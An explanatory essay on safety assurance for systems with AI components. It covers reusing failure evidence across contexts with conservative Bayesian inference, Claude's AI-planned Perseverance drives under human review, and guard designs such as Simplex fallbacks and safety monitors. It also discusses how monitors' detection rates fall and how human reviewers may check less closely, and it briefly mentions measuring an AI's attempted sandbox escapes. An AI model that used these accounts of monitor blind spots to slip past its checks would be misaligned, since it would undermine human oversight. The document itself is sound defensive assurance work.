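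Sometimes no adjustment should be made. If the two cities have the same weather but only the second counts drizzle as rain, the car's failure rate is still 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and reweighting would wrongly raise it. As Pearl and Bareinboim explain, the statistics alone may not be enough to identify the correct adjustment, so someone has to know why the figures differ.

Reweighting also goes wrong if the system changes how often a condition arises. Suppose an agent mishandles 0.1% of polite emails and 2% of angry ones, and 5% of a company's emails are angry before the agent arrives. The formula gives a failure rate of about 0.2%. If the agent's replies annoy customers and the share of angry emails rises to 20%, the rate will be about 0.5%. The assessor needs to know the share of angry emails while the agent is in use, which a short trial could measure.

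Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. If every mechanism might differ, nothing learned in one population helps with the other. When only some might differ, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that finds a valid formula whenever one exists, provided the diagram is correct.

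Reweighting can't help if the owner replaces the car's driving software with a system of a different class, because someone has to measure the rates in wet and dry conditions again. The weather records are still useful because they determine how much testing the new software needs in each condition.

### Doubt about whether the old record applies

Often nobody knows whether the target and the source have the same failure rate. The following calculation is a simple illustration, not an established method. Let r be the probability that the two rates are equal. If they aren't, assume the source's record is irrelevant.

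The calculation also needs a prior, which is a statement of how probable each possible failure rate was before anyone saw the trials. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean source trials, the probability that the target's rate is below 1 in 1,000 is

r × (1 − 0.999^(n+1)) + (1 − r) × 0.001.

| Probability that the rates are equal (r) | 300 clean source trials | 3,000 | 30,000 |
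|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

More source trials can't raise the confidence appreciably above r. They make the assessor surer about the source, but not about whether the target resembles it. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the rates are equal, a source record ten times as long would add almost nothing to her confidence.

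Trials on the target change r, but the uniform prior exaggerates their effect. With r at 0.2 and 3,000 clean source trials, 100 clean trials on the target would raise r to 0.96 and the confidence to 0.92. Under the uniform prior, an unrelated system fails half the time on average, so 100 clean trials look like strong evidence that the two systems are alike. If an unrelated target would more realistically fail on 1 in 200 trials, it would have a 61% chance of passing all 100, and r would rise only to 0.29 and the confidence to 0.27.

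Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the evidence needed for a reliability claim can depend on the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands support a 99% probability that software will handle the next 46 without failure. They then kept only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst about how that probability was spread within each range. Under those assumptions, the same claim required about 39,000 to 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on the ranges.

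### The worst case over all acceptable priors

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, rather than choosing a complete prior. She then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after being updated with the test results.

Suppose she is 80% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 trials, and has no defensible opinion beyond that. She wants to claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts 80% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. A system just over the limit is the hardest kind of unacceptable system to detect, because it is the most likely to pass the tests. After n clean trials, the confidence is

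(0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This is 0.83 after 200 clean trials and reaches 0.95 after about 1,730. Salako and Muhammad point out that the result is cautious only relative to the beliefs she stated. If her 80% was too high, the result will be too high as well.

### Winter evidence for summer driving

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses this method to give an old record partial credit, whereas official reuse rules tend to accept or reject the whole record. In the paper's example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Only the car's environment changes. Each trial is a scenario, or short episode of driving.

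The numbers in this example do not come from a real car. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. She is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, partly because 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% in winter. She is assessing the claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises the worst-case confidence in the claim from 0.844 to about 0.899, and the benefit levels off.

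The saving of 120 scenarios is plausible, but the confidence figures look too high. The paper omits its proof, and the following prior meets all of its stated conditions:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.887 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.819 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.301 |
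| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

Only the first and last rows meet the summer claim, and the last is impossible after a clean winter. The confidence is therefore

(0.7 × 0.887) / (0.7 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.819 + 0.1 × 0.301) = 0.847.

One acceptable prior gives 0.847, so the worst case across all acceptable priors can't be higher. Without the winter record, the same prior gives 0.827. An assessor with no winter record would need about 360 clean summer scenarios to reach 0.847, so the 1,000 winter scenarios replace at most about 160 summer ones.

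The shares of difficult scenarios also aren't enough to support the 90%. If the car fails in 1 in 1,000 difficult scenarios in winter but 2 in 1,000 in summer, perhaps because of low sun, difficult scenarios will cause more failures in summer even though there are fewer of them.

### When a longer record reduces confidence

In the table's second row, the car is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer. Few people would believe this, but none of the assessor's stated beliefs rules it out, and each clean winter scenario makes it more probable relative to the other rows. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, confidence in the summer claim would be at most 0.76, which is lower than it would be with no winter record.

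Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, found this effect in earlier work that covers improved versions of a system as well as new environments. In one example, a company wants to be 95% confident that its car causes no more than one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. It is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that. With no other evidence, it needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal event.

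Now suppose the company has 460 million clean miles in another city and is 95% confident that the new city is no worse. The formula reduces the requirement to about 17 million new miles. In this example, a record of 460 million old miles helps the most, and further clean miles in the old city reduce the worst-case confidence in the new one. When the company's confidence that the new city is no worse falls below its 90% confidence in the car itself, the exact level of confidence in the new city makes no difference.

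Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a worst case in which excellent performance in one place implies poor performance in another. They advise the assessor to check for mistakes and to look for a justified belief she forgot to state. She shouldn't discard the result just because she dislikes it, or choose whichever form of belief gives the most favourable answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stop at 1,000 winter scenarios, so their example shows the benefit levelling off but doesn't reach the point where it would reverse.

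### Track records of earlier systems

A company may have no record for a new program but a good record for its earlier ones. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much such a record supports the claim that the new program is perfect.

They begin with a simple model in which every program from a development process is either perfect or fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. Before seeing the record, the assessor has a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time, and a 10% doubt that it does so at least 99% of the time. If all the earlier programs have clean records, the 5% doubt falls as follows:

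| Earlier programs | Clean demands for each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

A program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would almost certainly fail within 10,000 demands, so running each program for longer than that adds almost no evidence. Testing more programs helps much more, because a process that produces perfect programs 90% of the time has a 35% chance of producing ten in a row but only a 0.5% chance of producing fifty.

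Zhao and colleagues consider this model unrealistic because it fixes the failure rate of every imperfect program. When they allowed any rate and asked the assessor to state very few beliefs, ten clean programs increased her doubt from 5% to as much as 5.7%. This could happen because her few beliefs didn't rule out a process that produces imperfect programs reliable enough to pass, which would also explain the clean records. Stating a few more beliefs, including a limit on how often the process produces such programs, often solved the problem. In the best case, 50 clean programs reduced her doubt to about 0.05%.

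Few companies have 50 earlier programs that are similar enough. The strongest case is a single product line with the same team, methods and working conditions. Zhao and colleagues note that the same calculation can apply to one component installed at many sites, with each site replacing a program. A pressure limiter that has worked in 50 plants for a year may provide better evidence for another plant than one that has worked in a single plant for 50 years, provided the new plant belongs to the same general population as the others.

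### Justifying "no worse" across classes

To use conservative Bayesian inference when a language model replaces a controller, an assessor would need a reason to believe that the language model is no worse. Salako and colleagues list several grounds for such a belief:

- Developers built the new system to the same specification, using methods known to produce more reliable systems.
- They removed known defects from the old system and changed nothing else.
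- They added an independent safety monitor that can step in.
- The old record comes from tests that included more than the usual share of difficult cases.
- The same component is moving to an environment with fewer difficult inputs.

Removing defects, testing on difficult cases and moving to an easier environment all leave the system the same or nearly the same, so none of them helps when the new system computes its outputs in a different way. Better development methods could in principle justify the belief that a system of a different class is no worse than the old one, but Salako and colleagues say that confidence in this should normally come from the history of similar systems. For a language model, this would mean finding earlier cases in which a language model replaced a controller in similar work and someone measured the failure rates of both. Even if the language model was no worse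 in all of the first ten cases, at 95% confidence the chance that it would be worse in the next could be as high as 26%. It would take 29 such cases to bring that limit below 10%.

Adding a monitor to a system can justify carrying over the old evidence, whatever class of AI the monitor belongs to. Suppose a hospital keeps its sepsis classifier and adds a language model that can raise extra alerts but can't cancel or delay any. The classifier still flags every patient it would have flagged before, so its miss rate is an upper limit on the combined system's miss rate for the same population of patients. The extra alerts may still cause harm if nurses respond by ignoring more alerts, so the argument doesn't rule out an increase in missed treatment.

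This argument fails if the language model replaces the classifier or can suppress its alerts. Without a direct trial or a relevant history, the assessor can't justify any figure for the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one, and should give no credit for the classifier's miss rate.

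## What to check when one system combines several classes

Evidence about one part of a system may not cover the other parts, especially when they belong to different classes. An assessor needs to know what each part can do without the others, and which other parts could stop its mistakes. For example, two of the Perseverance rover's drives in December 2025 combined a language model, a simulation, human reviewers and the rover's own navigation software.

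### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

Rover drivers on Earth normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that generative AI created the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which can interpret images as well as text. It used orbital images and slope data to identify boulder fields, outcrops and sand ripples, then generated a path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued its own work and wrote the commands.

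| Stage | Authority | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude drafts the waypoints | Advises; people decide whether to send the plan | Two drives; neither JPL nor Anthropic gives an error rate for the drafts |
| A simulation checks the commands | Reports problems to the engineers | Daily use on the mission; it covered over 500,000 variables |
| Engineers review the plan | Can change or reject it | 28 years of human route planning over several missions; images from the ground |
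| The rover's navigation steers between waypoints | Acts alone, inside zones set beforehand | A mathematical argument about its path check, field tests on Earth and earlier drives on Mars |

The table leaves out the Onboard Planner, which only schedules drives. The 500,000 variables are quantities in the simulation, not separate trials. JPL says the simulation ensured that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. These are different checks, because compatible commands can still lead the rover into a hazard.

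The engineers made only minor changes, but one matters for judging the evidence. According to Anthropic, the drivers also had ground-level photographs that Claude had not been given. These showed the sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. This is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. A second reviewer with only the orbital images might have missed the same detail, so the drivers' review was valuable partly because they had different information.

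People also set other limits. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* explains that on 10 December the drivers planned the first short part of the route from the rover's own images. The self-driving software could choose paths only inside marked "keep-in zones".

The navigation software protects the rover better against some hazards than others. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes its path check, ACE. For each position on a possible path, ACE finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch. It then calculates the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the body, and compares them with the safety limits. This works well for rocks. Soft sand is harder because a height map doesn't show how far a wheel will sink. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in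 2009 and was never freed. Otsu and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may need to allow for slip and sinkage.

ACE would have been a strong second defence against a rock that Claude had overlooked, but catching overlooked soft sand would have depended much more on the drivers. An assessor should therefore trace each hazard through the system separately, because only one of four stages of checking may be able to detect it.

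### What two successful drives show

The drives show that Claude can draft a route that experienced drivers accept with small changes, and that the combined system can work on Mars, but not how reliably it works. With no failures in two trials, the exact zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 78% on the failure rate. Counting each ten-metre segment as a trial would give about 46 trials and a limit of about 6%, but the segments weren't independent because they shared a model, a small area and the same kind of images.

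Even these limits apply to the whole arrangement, not to Claude alone. If Claude had drafted a route into deep sand and the drivers had moved the route, the drive would still have counted as a success.

JPL could measure Claude's own error rate by keeping every draft as Claude wrote it and having drivers mark the ones that would have endangered the rover, including any they corrected. Anyone who wanted to send Claude's plans without review would need that rate, just as a customer without a sandbox needs the rate of attempted escapes. The rate would apply only to the same version of Claude with a similar harness, data and instructions.

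### A guard with a proof

Some guards switch control to a simpler system rather than only blocking another system's output. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller runs the system until the system approaches the edge of its safe range, when a decision module switches control to a verified fallback.

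The chemical reactor described earlier shows how such a guard can be proved safe. Its temperature deviation follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and the equipment can add or remove at most 1 degree per step, so it can't recover from a deviation of 5 degrees or more. Suppose a neural network proposes each command u. The guard calculates the next deviation, 1.2x + u, and accepts the command only if that deviation is at most 4.9 degrees in either direction. Otherwise, the old controller chooses the command for that step.

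If the deviation starts within 4.9 degrees, it stays there. When the guard accepts a command, the next deviation is within 4.9 degrees because the guard has just checked it. When the guard refuses one, the old controller corrects the temperature, and the next deviation is at most

1.2 × 4.9 − 1 = 4.88 degrees.

The same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it would still hold if engineers replaced the network with a language model or a random number generator. The reactor might run badly, but it would stay within the limit.

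The proof does depend on the equation. If a new catalyst raises the coefficient from 1.2 to 1.8, a reactor that is 4 degrees too hot and receives no cooling will reach 7.2 degrees above target at the next step. The guard, still using 1.2, would predict 4.8 degrees and allow the reactor to go without cooling. The old controller would also fail, because it is unstable with the new coefficient.

A second monitor can check the equation while the system runs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises a method by Fulton and Platzer that pairs a controller monitor, which checks the commands, with a model monitor, which checks whether the real system still matches the model in the proof. With the new catalyst, a deviation of 0.5 degrees would grow to 0.9 degrees if no command were given, instead of the predicted 0.6. An alarm at that point would give people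 a chance to shut down the reaction while the temperature was still close to its target.

When the guard takes over also matters. If it monitored only the temperature and not the proposed commands, it would have to take over at a deviation of about 3.3 degrees. From 3.4 degrees, one command to heat by a degree would raise the deviation to 5.08, which is too high for the fallback to correct.

Researchers have tried a new proposer (the part that suggests actions) with Perseverance's existing path check, ACE. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes learned rules of thumb that sort possible paths before ACE examines them. Good sorting saves time, since *MLNav* (2022) reports that each check takes 12 milliseconds on a processor similar to the rover's, or about 4.5 seconds for the 377 checks in its baseline. If the rules sorted badly, the rover would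 waste time, but no path would skip the check.

ACE's proof assumes that the height map is correct. When Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover 130 metres on Earth, camera errors meant that all the true values fell within ACE's limits in only 98.74% of samples. Adding a margin of 15 millimetres to the heights raised this to 100%. They tested the margin on the same 130 metres, so a drive on different ground would be better evidence that 15 millimetres is enough.

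### A guard with a measured detection rate

Many guards can't block every unsafe output. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, distinguish complete checkers, which are specified to catch every wrong output, from partial checkers, which are designed to catch only some. A program that encrypts messages can have a complete checker that decrypts each result and compares it with the original. A rule that blocks refunds above £20 is only a partial check on a refund agent, because it allows a £15 refund that the customer wasn't owed.

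A partial guard's detection rate depends on the errors it receives. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is unsafe and the guard catches 99% of those. The rate of unsafe plans that get through is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A better proposer makes only 1 unsafe plan in 1,000, but the guard catches just 50% of them:

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

The whole system is five times more dangerous, even though the proposer is ten times safer. An assessor who assumed the guard would still catch 99% would predict a rate of 1 in 100,000, fifty times too low.

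This could happen if, for example, a guard catches every plan that hits a rock but none that enters soft sand. The table gives counts per 10,000 plans.

| Proposer | Plans that hit rocks | Plans that enter sand | Share caught | Unsafe plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 99 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| New, avoids more rocks | 9 | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| New, avoids rocks by crossing sand | 5 | 5 | 50% | 5 |

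The guard's detection rate can fall without the system becoming less safe. The proposer whose only change is that it avoids more rocks lowers the rate to 90%, but no more unsafe plans get through. The system becomes less safe when the new proposer makes more of the errors that the guard misses.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved five versions of it. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without a monitor that could brake. The monitor was an ordinary program that used laser measurements of nearby objects. With normal traffic and no monitor, the last version crashed 0.29 times per kilometre, compared with 0.50 for the second version. But the monitor prevented only 57% of the last version's crashes, compared with 76% of the second's.

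Crashes with the monitor switched on rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre between the second version and the last, averaged over four levels of traffic. If the researchers had assumed that the monitor's detection rate was unchanged, they would have underestimated the last version's crash rate by 39%. The simulated cars were very unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common in real ones, but their result shows that a safety argument can't simply assume that the effect is absent. They recommend testing the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

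Doubt about a proof has a different effect from a partial detection rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider two-part systems with one part that is "possibly perfect". Suppose an assessor has a 1% doubt that a guard is perfect, and pessimistically assumes that an imperfect guard blocks nothing. If that doubt is independent of the proposer's errors and 1 in 100 of the proposer's plans is unsafe, the probability that an unsafe plan gets through is 1 in 10,000, the same as with a 99% detection rate. Improving the proposer to 1 unsafe plan in 1,000 reduces that probability to 1 in 100,000, because the doubt about the guard doesn't depend on which errors the proposer makes.

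Detection rates are also easy to measure badly. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into guards for robots, and most of its counts of violations come from the guard layer's own log, which can't include violations the guard misses. The researchers checked outcomes independently only in a controlled pouring experiment. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes comparing the system with and without its monitor to measure the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Availability matters because a guard that stopped every action would make the system safe but useless.

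### The case for assuring the system and not its AI component

Engineers can sometimes show that a system is safe without showing that its AI is safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper at the ESREL safety conference, that this is often the better strategy. They point out that testing and formal verification both fall short for large neural networks, and that using only AI techniques engineers can verify would remove much of the reason for using AI.

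In many plants, an independent safety function already shuts down the process in an emergency. With that in place, the AI can run the plant, and a monitor returns control to the old controller if the process starts to go wrong. Winther and Fredriksen say the engineers need to show that the AI and the monitor don't affect the safety function. They describe the AI's mistakes mainly as a reliability problem, because the mistakes may cause shutdowns but the safety function still prevents accidents.

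That is slightly too optimistic, because safety functions sometimes fail. An AI that triggers them more often can therefore cause more accidents, as in the earlier example where bad advice tripled the number of dangerous pressure rises. The assessor also has to check that the AI doesn't create kinds of emergency that the safety function handles poorly.

Other plants have no independent safety function, and the old controller keeps them safe. In that case Winther and Fredriksen require evidence for three claims:

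- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the system safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

None of these claims requires an error rate for the AI. The AI could even keep learning while in use, as long as the evidence covers anything it might do.

Grosvenor and colleagues apply a similar principle in GURU, a system that their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against fixed limits, and a validated physics program or algorithm makes the final decision, which a person can override. The developers contrast this with a language model in a harness, where the same model may propose an action and judge it. They argue that a model's confidence in its own answer can't replace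 an independent check, because the model's blind spots affect both. Claude's critique of its own waypoints may have improved the route, but by that standard it wasn't an independent safety check.

MSBAI reports that GURU raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable answer from under 1% to 74% in 100 cases with unfamiliar aircraft shapes. This is evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the rules engine would miss. The developers say the design transfers between fields, even though the models, physics programs and rules may all change. Only the method carries over, so each new set of rules needs its own validation. The developers also claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance now "requires this pattern", but the sources they list include a proposed rule, concept papers and research articles.

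### Where guards fall short

A guard that refuses an action needs a safe fallback. A rover can often stop and wait for instructions, but an aircraft in flight can't. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that the fallback may not take over in time if a system changes quickly. They suggest that cars could stay in lane by following a cable under the road, but this would work only on roads that have one. They conclude that "we are stuck" if the safety function itself needs AI and nobody can assure that AI.

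Guards also need a definition of harm. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor can raise an alarm about unsafe behaviour when engineers have a clear safety specification. For a neural network without one, the monitor has to estimate whether the network is likely to be wrong, and that estimate has its own error rate. Engineers can prove that an agent's refunds stay within a £20 limit, but the proof covers only the size of each refund, and no similar rule can block every misleading reply to a customer.

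When the guard is a person, their detection rate can change even if the model stays the same. Winther and Fredriksen leave human interaction with AI out of their paper, but human drivers adjusted Perseverance's route near the sand ripples. Anthropic reports that engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed for route planning. The review may be as careful as before if the time is saved in drafting, but more mistakes will get through if drivers come to trust the drafts and check them less closely.

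Suppose 1 draft in 100 is dangerous. Drivers who catch 95% of these let through 5 dangerous drafts in every 10,000, and drivers who catch 60% let through 40. Even the less careful drivers would have an 82% chance of completing 50 drives without letting a dangerous plan through, so the decline could go unnoticed for a long time. The mission could measure it sooner by giving drivers some drafts with known dangers, in a rehearsal that can't send commands to Mars, and counting how many they catch.
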